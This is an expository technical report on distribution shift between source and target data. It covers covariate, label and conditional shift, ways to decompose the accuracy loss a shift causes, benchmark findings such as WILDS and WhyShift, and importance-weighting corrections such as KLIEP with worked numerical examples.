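# Distribution shift between source and target data: covariate shift, conditional shift, and alignment by optimal transport

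## Source, target and the kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is used on. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama et al., 2009) gives the example of an email spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time spam may look different. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model from another hospital has the same problem if its patients are older or its scanners newer. Textbook learning methods assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation methods try to compensate for differences between them.

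### The setting

The source domain is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is the one on which the model will have to work. In both, an example is a pair: an input x (a scan, a list of symptoms, an email) and a label y (ill or healthy, spam or not). A model h turns x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake. The expected error, or risk, is the average price over the whole distribution, which Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, write as

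R[h] = E[ℓ(y, h(x))].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. It can't be computed exactly because the distribution is unknown, so training minimizes the average loss over a sample. Learning theory guarantees that this average is close to the true risk when the sample is large and the class of candidate models is not too rich. This guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the sample, so a large source sample gives an accurate estimate of the source risk but, on its own, no information about the target risk. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that performance on the target can be arbitrarily poor if the two domains may differ in any way. Every correction method therefore has to assume that something stays the same across the two domains.

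In unsupervised domain adaptation, the source data have labels and the target data do not. The second hospital, for example, has its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses. We can estimate the whole source distribution, Pₛ(x, y), and the distribution of target inputs, Pₜ(x), but we don't know how the target labels relate to those inputs. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, thought that few people should work without target labels for long. He wrote that in most realistic cases a practitioner would be negligent not to check a model in its actual environment before rolling it out, and that even a few target labels give a lot of information about the shift.

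### What can change between the two

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

The left-hand split starts with an input, which then receives a label according to the labelling rule P(y|x), the probability of each label given that input. The right-hand split starts with a class, which has probability P(y), and then draws the input from the class-conditional distribution P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within that class. Both describe the same data equally well, but changing one factor of one split usually changes both factors of the other.

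Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but the labelling rule does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. Storkey's example is predicting a person's five-year risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for someone with given habits (ignoring passive smoking, as Storkey does).

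**Label shift** is a change in the class proportions P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but produce the same symptoms at both. Other names for it are prior shift, prior probability shift and target shift.

**Conditional shift** is a change in the labelling rule, so that the same input gets a different label, or the same labels with different probabilities. Revised treatment protocols can cause it by changing which outcome follows from a given set of patient features. Differences in how people assign labels can also cause it. Castro and colleagues mention international projects in which some centres use slightly different grading scales. When doctors replaced a definition of sepsis based on inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction, the labelled population changed even though the patients had not. Conditional shift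 is often called "concept shift" or "concept drift", though Lemberger and Panico, and Butler and colleagues, reserve "concept shift" for cases in which P(x) does not change.

If a new scanner renders the same pathology differently while the disease rate stays the same, P(x|y) changes but P(y) does not. This is **class-conditional shift**. If the second hospital has both the new scanner and more disease, P(y) and P(x|y) change together, which is called **generalized target shift**. Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021) remark in *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* that few methods had addressed it, compared with the simpler settings. This gap matters because mixed changes are probably the normal case, and Butler and colleagues judge that they are more common than not in healthcare.

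### Two meanings of "conditional shift"

The literature uses "conditional shift" in two senses. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019), by Bouvier, Very and colleagues, keeps that usage and calls a change in P(y|x) "concept drift". *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) still cites the older work under those names. Other writers use "conditional shift" to mean concept shift, a change in P(y|x). This report uses "conditional shift" for a change in the labelling rule P(y|x) and "class-conditional shift" for a change in P(x|y), even when discussing papers that use different terms.

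Covariate shift can change both P(y) and P(x|y), as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in every hospital a disease affects 1% of patients under sixty and 10% of those over sixty. Patients over sixty make up 20% of the source hospital and 80% of the target hospital. If age is the input x and illness is the label y, then P(x) differs between the hospitals while P(y|x) stays the same, so this is pure covariate shift. But the share of patients who are ill rises from 2.8% to 8.2%, and the share of ill patients who are over sixty rises from 71% to 98%. Judged only by the factorization P(y)P(x|y), the change also meets the bare definition of generalized target shift.

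Bayes' rule makes this general. Since P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y), a fixed labelling rule gives

Pₜ(x|y) / Pₛ(x|y) = [Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)] · [Pₛ(y) / Pₜ(y)].

For P(x|y) to stay fixed as well, the right-hand side must equal 1 for every input and every label that can occur with it. If there are two classes and some input can carry either label, both classes must have grown or shrunk by the same factor. Their proportions add up to one, so that factor is 1 and nothing has changed. Covariate shift between two classes therefore always changes P(x|y), unless the input fully determines the label. In that case no input belongs to both classes, and covariate shift and label shift can hold at once, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

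The opposite implication is nearly as strong. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) describes a change in P(x|y) as changing both P(x) and P(y|x) at once. Label shift also changes the labelling rule P(y|x), even though P(x|y) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which the disease causes the same symptoms as before but a person who shows them is more likely to have it.

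### One set of unlabelled data, three explanations

Without labels, the target data generally do not show which shift has occurred. At a hypothetical clinic, 10% of patients have an infection, and 90% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected have a fever. A patient with a fever therefore has a 50% chance of being infected. At a second clinic, half of all patients have a fever, but nobody has tested them for the infection. There are at least three possible explanations for the higher rate of fever.

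| What happened at the second clinic | What stayed fixed | Share of patients infected | Chance of infection, given a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse refers patients there on temperature alone (covariate shift) | Labelling rule | 26% | 50% |
| There is an outbreak (label shift) | Share with fever in each class | 50% | 90% |
| The thermometer reads high, so that all the infected and 44% of the uninfected register a fever (class-conditional shift) | Share of patients infected | 10% | 20% |

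The unlabelled records are the same in all three rows, but the right prediction for a feverish patient ranges from 20% to 90%. More such records would not narrow that range. We would need to know how the data came about, which the clinic might be able to tell us.

Unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out a kind of shift. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. Even a clinic full of infected patients would have a fever rate of only 90% here, so a rate of 95% would rule out label shift. Unlabelled data cannot rule out covariate shift as long as the target contains only inputs that the source can also produce, because any change in P(x) is then compatible with an unchanged labelling rule. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) calls class-conditional shift ill-posed in general, because source data and target inputs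 do not determine the target's P(x|y) unless one restricts how it may change. With a suitable restriction, matching P(x) alone can be enough to recover the rest, and much of the work on the subject proposes such restrictions.

### Which way the causes run

The covariate-shift assumption came from statistics, where it often holds by design. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira considered sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the investigator's choice of whom or what to measure makes the inputs unrepresentative of the population. He proposed weighting each observation by the ratio of the two input densities. In a 2009 chapter, Storkey matched each common form of shift with a causal model of how the data arise. He warned that a model of P(y|x) can do well for years in a stable environment and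 still fail under shift if the labels do not depend causally on the inputs.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, turned this into a general argument. They assume that the mechanism which produces an effect from a cause is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. When the inputs cause the labels, the mechanism is P(y|x). Covariate shift is then the natural assumption, because a change in the inputs is no reason to expect P(y|x) to change. When the labels cause the inputs, the mechanism is P(x|y). Their example is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If people start writing sevens more or less often, P(x|y) should stay the same but P(y|x) should change. The same applies to diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. *Diagnosing failures of fairness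 transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) treats many diagnostic tasks as cases where the labels cause the inputs, and many risk predictions, such as Storkey's smokers, as cases where the inputs cause the labels.

The 2012 paper makes a plausibility argument. It proves no theorems and treats only a cause and an effect with no hidden common cause. Under independence, a change in the input does not cause the mechanism to change, but the mechanism can still change for other reasons. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on the 2012 work, recalls the observation that many classifiers seem to predict causes from effects. Even so limited, the argument makes a stable labelling rule the less natural assumption for those tasks, which is uncomfortable for a field that started from covariate shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black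 Box Predictors* (2018) suggests that researchers had neglected the alternative because comparing the two input distributions is more intuitive when unlabelled inputs from both domains are available.

The causal direction between image and label depends on where the labels came from, and it can't be determined from the images alone. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. For example, if a photograph of a skin lesion is labeled with a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change the label, and the disease causes the image. If the label is instead a doctor's judgment from the photograph, such as "benign" or "suspicious", the image causes the label. The sensible assumption about shift would differ between these two cases even if the datasets contained identical photographs. Labels taken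 from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

The way patients enter a dataset can override the causal direction in determining the kind of shift. In the clinic with the referring nurse, infection causes fever, but the labelling rule is stable because the nurse selected patients only by the input. Selection that depends on both the input and the label can create associations that are absent from the biology of both domains, and removing them requires knowing how patients were selected.

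Papers disagree about how to classify differences between scanners. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists them under covariate shift. Butler and colleagues count different imaging equipment as a change in P(x|y), and Castro and colleagues give it a separate category, acquisition shift, in which the anatomy stays the same but the way it is translated into an image changes. The last two classifications are more convincing. If a new machine makes all tissue look brighter, a brightness that used to indicate a tumour may now indicate healthy tissue, so the labelling rule for that brightness has changed. If images are detailed enough to always identify their scanner, no image from the new machine could have come from the old one and the labelling rules cannot conflict, but then the source data contain no evidence about the labels of the new images. *General Quantification of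 Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of change in P(y|x) becomes ill-defined when the two supports (the sets of inputs that each domain can produce) do not match.

In a fictional example from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a new hospital. Investigators see that the input distributions differ and reweight the training data, with little effect. The two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient. Reweighting can change how much each recorded patient counts, but not the numbers themselves. The model needed a calibration that converts one monitor's readings into the other's.

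## How much accuracy a shift costs, and which kind is to blame

The investigators in the sepsis example knew that the inputs at the two hospitals differed, but not whether this had made the model worse. The harm depends on how the shift interacts with the model's weaknesses, so a small shift can severely reduce accuracy even though a large one can be harmless.

### How a shift raises error

Every model does worse on some inputs than on others. If a model that reads chest scans is less accurate on elderly patients, and a new hospital has more of them, the model's average error rises even though its accuracy on each kind of patient hasn't changed.

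The new hospital may also have kinds of patients that the source data doesn't include. A model trained only on adults will still output a diagnosis for a child. Some of these diagnoses will be right, but the source data has no examples we could use to tell which.

A model can also rely on a feature that predicts the label only in the source. Suppose doctors at the source hospital put a ruler beside a skin lesion when they suspect cancer. A model trained on their photographs can lower its training loss by treating the ruler as a sign of cancer, and it will then raise far too many false alarms at a hospital that puts a ruler in every photograph. Whether this drop in accuracy comes from covariate shift or conditional shift depends on the model's input. If the input is the whole photograph and the lesion alone determines the diagnosis, the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals. The drop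 then comes from covariate shift, because harmless lesions with rulers are rare at the source hospital and common at the other. If the input were only a record of whether a ruler was used, the chance of cancer given a ruler would be lower at the second hospital, which is conditional shift.

A change in the labelling rule can cause errors even in a model that was perfect on the source data. If doctors start calling one kind of lesion "suspicious" instead of "benign", a model that reproduces the old labels without error will be wrong about every lesion of that kind. More source data would not help, because it would also follow the old rule.

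### Splitting a loss into two parts

Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients in group A and 20% of patients in group B. At the source hospital, 90% of patients belong to group A, so the overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. At the target hospital, the groups are equally large. If the error within each group stayed the same, the overall error would be 12.5%. The change in the mix of patients causes this 6-point increase, which is the covariate part of the loss. If the error in group B also rises to 30%, because the same kinds of patients now get different labels, the overall error is 17.5%, and the extra 5 points are the conditional part.

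These sizes depend on the order of the steps. If we change the labels first, while group B is still 10% of patients, the error rises from 6.5% to 7.5%. The conditional part is then 1 percentage point and the covariate part is 10. New errors in group B raise the overall error more when the group is larger, and we can attribute that extra increase to either change only by convention.

Real inputs bring another difficulty, because some of them may occur in only one domain. Write rₛ(x) for the model's expected loss at input x when labels follow the source's labelling rule, and rₜ(x) for its expected loss under the target's rule. We can't compare the two at an input that one of the domains never produces. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore make the comparison over a shared distribution of inputs, with density

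pₘ(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)).

This density is high only where both the source density pₛ and the target density pₜ are high. The rise in risk then splits into three terms:

Rₜ − Rₛ = (Eₘ[rₛ] − Eₛ[rₛ]) + Eₘ[rₜ − rₛ] + (Eₜ[rₜ] − Eₘ[rₜ]).

The subscript on each E shows the input distribution used for that average. The left-hand bracket is large if the inputs common to both domains were already hard for the model. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes the labelling rule, so it measures the conditional shift. The right-hand bracket is large if the model does badly on inputs frequent in the target and rare in the source.

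Cai and colleagues can't sample from the shared distribution directly, so they reweight the data they have. They train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are the same size, each example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the other domain. An example that the classifier confidently assigns to its true domain therefore gets a weight close to zero.

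In the two-group example, the shared distribution is 79% group A and 21% group B. There are therefore at least three defensible ways to split the same 11-point loss.

| Mix at which one prices the new labels | Covariate part (points) | Conditional part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Target mix, 50% in group B | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Shared mix, 21% in group B | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Source mix, 10% in group B | 10.0 | 1.0 |

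With the shared mix, most of the extra damage falls in the covariate part, because the right-hand bracket already uses the target's labelling rule. The conditional part can therefore be small under this method even when the labelling rule has changed badly for inputs now common in the target.

The decomposition therefore works only if the domains share some support. It also requires labelled target data, since rₜ appears in two of the terms. Cai and colleagues intend it for users with enough target labels to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. They tested the method on US census data, where they could create shifts of a known kind. In one test they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, without using education as an input, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the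 drop to the change in the labelling rule and 2.1 to the change in the inputs, with standard errors of about one point per term. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Whether a shift is conditional thus depends partly on which variables someone has recorded.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed the accuracy loss of about 17 points almost entirely to inputs that were rare or absent in the source, and none of it to a change in the labelling rule. New data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead contained too many young people, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

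They also split the accuracy lost by two networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Here they used the networks' learned features instead of the raw inputs. A standard network lost 7.4 points, all through changes in the distribution of its features. A network trained to make source and target features look alike was no more accurate on the target. It lost only 1.7 points through changes in the feature distribution, but another 5.3 because the same features now went with different labels.

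### The first WILDS gaps

Many of the best-known measurements of lost accuracy come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on each dataset and compared their results in and out of distribution. In Camelyon17, where the task is to identify tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital absent from training, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points between training runs. In iWildCam, the task is to name the animal in photographs from 323 automatic cameras. The score is macro F1, which reflects both missed animals and false identifications and gives every species equal weight. It fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras absent from training.

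Both comparisons use different test images for the two scores, so part of the gap could come from harder images at the new sites. For example, Koh and colleagues note that densely planted wheat heads are hard to count, so a detector would do worse in a densely planted region even if all its training images came from there. Keeping the test data fixed and varying the training data avoids this problem, but it requires many labeled examples from the target. Koh and colleagues considered the simpler comparison adequate for iWildCam because they had randomly assigned a large number of cameras to source and target. That argument is much weaker for Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals.

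WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in performance under shift. Koh and colleagues also list shifts they left out because performance dropped little, such as recognizing objects from a car in new locations and judging the sentiment of reviews by new users. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do. Its scores also come from networks of around 2020.

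### Which kind dominates in tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the accuracy gaps on tables of census and traffic records into covariate and conditional parts, which Koh and colleagues did not do. It uses the decomposition from Cai and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a testbed, WhyShift, to compare 22 methods on shifts between places and between years. They chose the seven cases below to cover a wide range. The losses are for a well-tuned XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The last column shows how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy across all the models they trained; 1 means a perfect straight line.

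| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to the labelling rule | Fit between source and target accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
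| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues analysed 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Changes in P(y|x) accounted for most of the loss in 80% of these pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their analysis. They also give 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, so it isn't clear how many pairs with smaller losses they excluded. With either percentage, methods that assume a fixed labelling rule are making an assumption that fails for most of these pairs.

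They attribute the shift to missing variables, as in the West Virginia experiment. A census table omits much of what determines a person's income, and the omitted factors differ between California and Puerto Rico. They expect less of this in images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to label it. The popular tabular benchmarks that compare demographic groups also showed little of it, which may be why researchers had overlooked the problem.

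In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a version of the same study last revised in August 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs in three tabular datasets, and contrasted it with images, where changes in P(x) dominate. Hongseok Namkoong co-authored all these studies and the decomposition itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

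Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), an independent group, found a different pattern in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, which they had also selected for having a gap. The best tuned tree models lost between 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. The loss rose with the change in class proportions P(y), with a correlation of about 0.7, but had no clear relation to their measures of change in P(x) or P(y|x).

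This correlation does not show that label shift caused the losses, because class proportions also change when the inputs change under a fixed labelling rule, as in the earlier example of older patients, and when the labelling rule itself changes. One of the largest losses, 22.6 points, was in predicting whether people will repay a home equity loan. For that task, Gardner and colleagues separated source from target by an outside estimate of each borrower's risk. If that estimate is one of the model's inputs, the selection is on an input, and the change in repayment rates results from covariate shift. A correlation with P(y) can't distinguish these cases, whereas WhyShift at least splits the loss directly.

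The two groups also disagree about whether models with higher source accuracy have higher target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two, but they pooled all tasks and models, so some of the correlation may come from tasks that are easy in both domains. Liu and colleagues looked at one shift at a time and found a close relationship only where changes in the inputs dominated. Their comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing among models for a single new hospital.

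### Current pretrained and language models

Models pretrained on large and varied data can still lose accuracy under shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine networks that are pretrained on many tables and then take a new table's labelled rows as context, without retraining. On three of the TableShift tasks, the loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The largest loss was in predicting high blood lead in children across poverty levels. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task, but they also report slight improvements for some.

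These figures can't be compared with the much larger ones from 2023, because a change in class proportions alone can change accuracy a great deal without affecting ROC-AUC. The source test set for the home equity task had only 278 cases, few enough for chance to produce a gap of several hundredths. Loza and colleagues found that pretraining on real tables raised scores on the target data but did not narrow the gap between source and target.

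*Beyond IID* (2026) ranks models on 142 datasets instead of measuring gaps in accuracy. In its rankings, tabular foundation models lead on small and randomly split data, but older tree-based and neural methods still beat them when the test cases come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country.

Camera-trap photographs remain hard for pretrained image models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, does poorly on iWildCam without fine-tuning on the task. In *WildIng* (2026), a model built for new locations scores 50.1% on one set of camera-trap photographs and 40.0% on another. Both sets lie outside its training data, so the 10-point difference does not measure a drop from in-distribution accuracy. The second set may simply contain harder photographs, the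 problem Koh and colleagues described with wheat.

For language models, Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a design close to the cleaner one, keeping the test prompts fixed and varying the training data. The prompts were real ones sent to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, group of users or place. Each model then answered prompts from another period, group or place, as did a copy fine-tuned on data that matched those prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

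| What differed between training and test prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

An answer can lose a comparison by a little, so losing an average of 73% of comparisons does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The effect of time may be smaller because of the experiment's design, in which the rival model drew on the same earlier months as well as the later ones. For English prompts, the results for user groups and places are surprisingly lopsided. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send variations of the same template, so the rival models may have trained on near copies of some test prompts. The experiment shows that the source of fine-tuning data matters a lot for small models, but it does not measure how much the leading systems of 2026 lose when their users change.

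### What the inputs alone can show

All these measurements used answers or labels from the target. Without them, we can still run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The classifier in Cai and colleagues' method can be used for this test. We mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, train the classifier on half of them to tell source from target, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy should be near 50%. To see how far it can differ from 50% by chance, we shuffle which inputs are marked as source or target and repeat the procedure. An accuracy well outside that range means that P(x) has changed.

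The classifier can also help identify which features changed. In their test with young people, Cai and colleagues found that age was the most important feature in the classifier. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes describing the shift more fully, using a map that sends each source point to a target point instead of the usual comparison of averages.

Such tests cannot detect a change in P(y|x) because they don't use the labels. If graders adopt a stricter definition of disease while the patients stay the same, the classifier will stay at 50% accuracy no matter how many scans it is given. A positive result, like the one the test would give for the fevers at the second clinic, also doesn't identify the kind of shift.

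The size of a change in P(x) also doesn't reliably indicate how much performance will drop. Seegmiller and Preum scored the similarity between sets of prompts. Random samples of the same prompts averaged 0.96, prompts from different user groups about 0.6, and prompts from different places about 0.05. Yet models lost the same share of comparisons across user groups as across places. Within each kind of split, larger shifts tended to come with more losses.

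In the example with groups A and B, the target hospital can see without labels that half of its patients now belong to group B. If it assumes that the labelling rule has not changed, it can forecast an error of 12.5%. It needs labels to find out that the error is really 17.5%. A random sample of 200 labelled patients would estimate that figure to within about 5 points, which is enough to show that the error has risen well above the original 6.5%. Finding the cause takes more labels, because only about 100 of those patients would be in group B. An error of 30% among them would have a margin of about 9 points, so the sample would barely rule out the old rate of 20%.

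## Correcting covariate shift by reweighting the training data

In the example with groups A and B, the target hospital has five times the source's share of group B patients. If the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals, we can make the source data resemble the target by importance weighting, which here means giving each group B patient a weight of 5 and each group A patient a weight of 5/9.

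### Where the weights come from

The target risk of a model h is

Rₜ[h] = ∫∫ ℓ(y, h(x)) pₜ(y|x) pₜ(x) dy dx.

Under covariate shift the labelling rule is stable, so we can replace pₜ(y|x) with pₛ(y|x). We then multiply and divide by pₛ(x), which requires pₛ(x) to be above zero wherever pₜ(x) is. Writing w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) for the importance weight gives

Rₜ[h] = ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(y, h(x)) pₛ(y|x) pₛ(x) dy dx = Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(y, h(x))].

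The right-hand side is an average over the source, so once we know w, we can estimate it from labelled source data and train a model to minimize it. In the two-group example, it equals 0.9 × 5/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 12.5%, the same forecast as before. This forecast depends on the labelling rule staying the same.

Assuming a stable labelling rule is safest when we know how the data were generated. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) uses importance weights to fill in missing values in tables. Rows with a recorded value are the source, and rows without one are the target. If the chance that a value is missing depends only on the recorded columns, the rule linking those columns to the value is the same in both sets of rows.

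The other requirement, called overlap, is that the source covers the target's support. Suppose that 30% of the target's patients are children and the source has only adults. The weighted risk then covers only the other 70% of patients, and the true weights average 0.7 instead of 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with no overlap. The inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points only in the other two. Predicting 1 for the upper half and predicting 1 for the left half both give the correct label for every source point, but on the target the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. Weighting can't help us choose between the rules, because every source point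 has a weight of zero.

### Estimating the weights

We rarely know the two densities. Estimating each one and dividing tends to work poorly, because density estimation is hard in high dimensions, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. The usual methods estimate the ratio directly from the two sets of inputs.

One option is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as Cai and colleagues did for their decomposition. If the two samples are the same size, Bayes' rule gives

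w(x) = P(target | x) / P(source | x).

If the samples differ in size, we multiply the odds by the number of source inputs and divide by the number of target inputs. In the two-group example, a group B patient comes from the target with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5. The classifier's probabilities need to be accurate, especially near 100%. If it gives 99% where the right figure is 98%, the weight is 99 instead of 49.

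Kernel mean matching instead chooses a weight for each source example so that weighted averages over the source match plain averages over the target. In the two-group example it is enough to match the share of patients in group B, since 0.1 × w = 0.5 gives a weight of 5. With richer inputs we would want to match many averages, such as those of age, age squared and age times blood pressure. If φ(x) is the list of all these features, the method minimizes

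‖ (1/nₛ) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/nₜ) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the xᵢ are the nₛ source inputs and the x′ⱼ the nₜ target inputs. It keeps the weights between zero and a ceiling, with an average close to 1. A kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, makes it possible to match a very large set of features without listing them.

The weights from kernel mean matching depend on the kernel's width, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Sugiyama and colleagues object that there is no good way to choose this width. The method gives weights only for the source inputs it was fitted to, so we can't check them on held-out inputs. We also can't just pick the width that gives the final model the best cross-validation score, because under covariate shift that score is biased unless we already have the right weights.

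Sugiyama and colleagues therefore proposed KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure. It models the weight as a sum of Gaussian bumps,

ŵ(x) = Σₖ αₖ K(x, cₖ), with every αₖ ≥ 0.

The centres cₖ are randomly chosen target inputs, because the weight tends to be large where target inputs are common. Multiplying ŵ(x) by the source density gives an estimate of the target density. KLIEP looks for the αₖ that bring this estimate closest to the true target density, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to the problem

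maximize Σⱼ log ŵ(x′ⱼ) subject to (1/nₛ) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1.

The sum increases with the weights at target inputs, while the constraint keeps the average weight over the source at 1. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is a global one. In the two-group example, KLIEP maximizes ½ log w_A + ½ log w_B subject to 0.9 w_A + 0.1 w_B = 1, and the solution is again 5/9 and 5. To choose the kernel width, we fit ŵ on some of the target inputs and pick the width with the highest average log ŵ on the rest, which requires no labels.

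In their simulations, KLIEP tended to estimate the weights better than existing methods, including a classifier based on logistic regression. Their convergence proofs assume that the true ratio has an upper bound and a lower bound above zero. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers ratios without an upper bound. KLIEP's constraint can also hide a failure of overlap. At the hospital with children, the true weights average 0.7 because some of its patients are missing from the training data, but KLIEP forces the average to 1.

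### How much data the weights leave

Even with exact weights, a few source examples can end up with most of the total weight. Suppose that source inputs follow the normal distribution N(0, 1) and target inputs follow N(m, 1). Then

w(x) = exp(−(x − m)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(mx − m²/2).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. When the weights average 1, it is n / Eₛ[w²]. Here

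Eₛ[w²] = exp(−m²) Eₛ[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) exp(2m²) = exp(m²),

so the effective sample size is n / exp(m²).

| Shift m | Effective sample size from 1,000 source points | Source points above the target's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 159 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.3 |

Both densities are positive everywhere, so overlap holds at every m. But at m = 3, only one or two of the 1,000 source points lie above the target's mean, where half of the target lies. Normal distributions don't meet the stricter version of overlap used by Johansson and colleagues, which requires the source density to stay above some fixed positive number throughout the target's support.

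If the inputs have d independent coordinates and each shifts by 1, the weight is the product of d one-dimensional weights. The mean of its square is exp(d), so the effective sample size is n / exp(d). For 1,000 points, this is 368 with one coordinate and less than one with seven. A modest shift in each coordinate can therefore make weighting useless when there are many coordinates.

In practice we estimate the effective sample size from the weights, as (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ². This estimate can be far too high. At m = 3, most of Eₛ[w²] comes from source points near x = 6, and only about one draw in a billion lies above 6. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no points near 6, so its weights look more even than they should.

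The effective sample size also limits theoretical guarantees for neural networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a bound on target error in which the model complexity term is proportional to √(Eₛ[w²] / n), which is one over the square root of the effective sample size.

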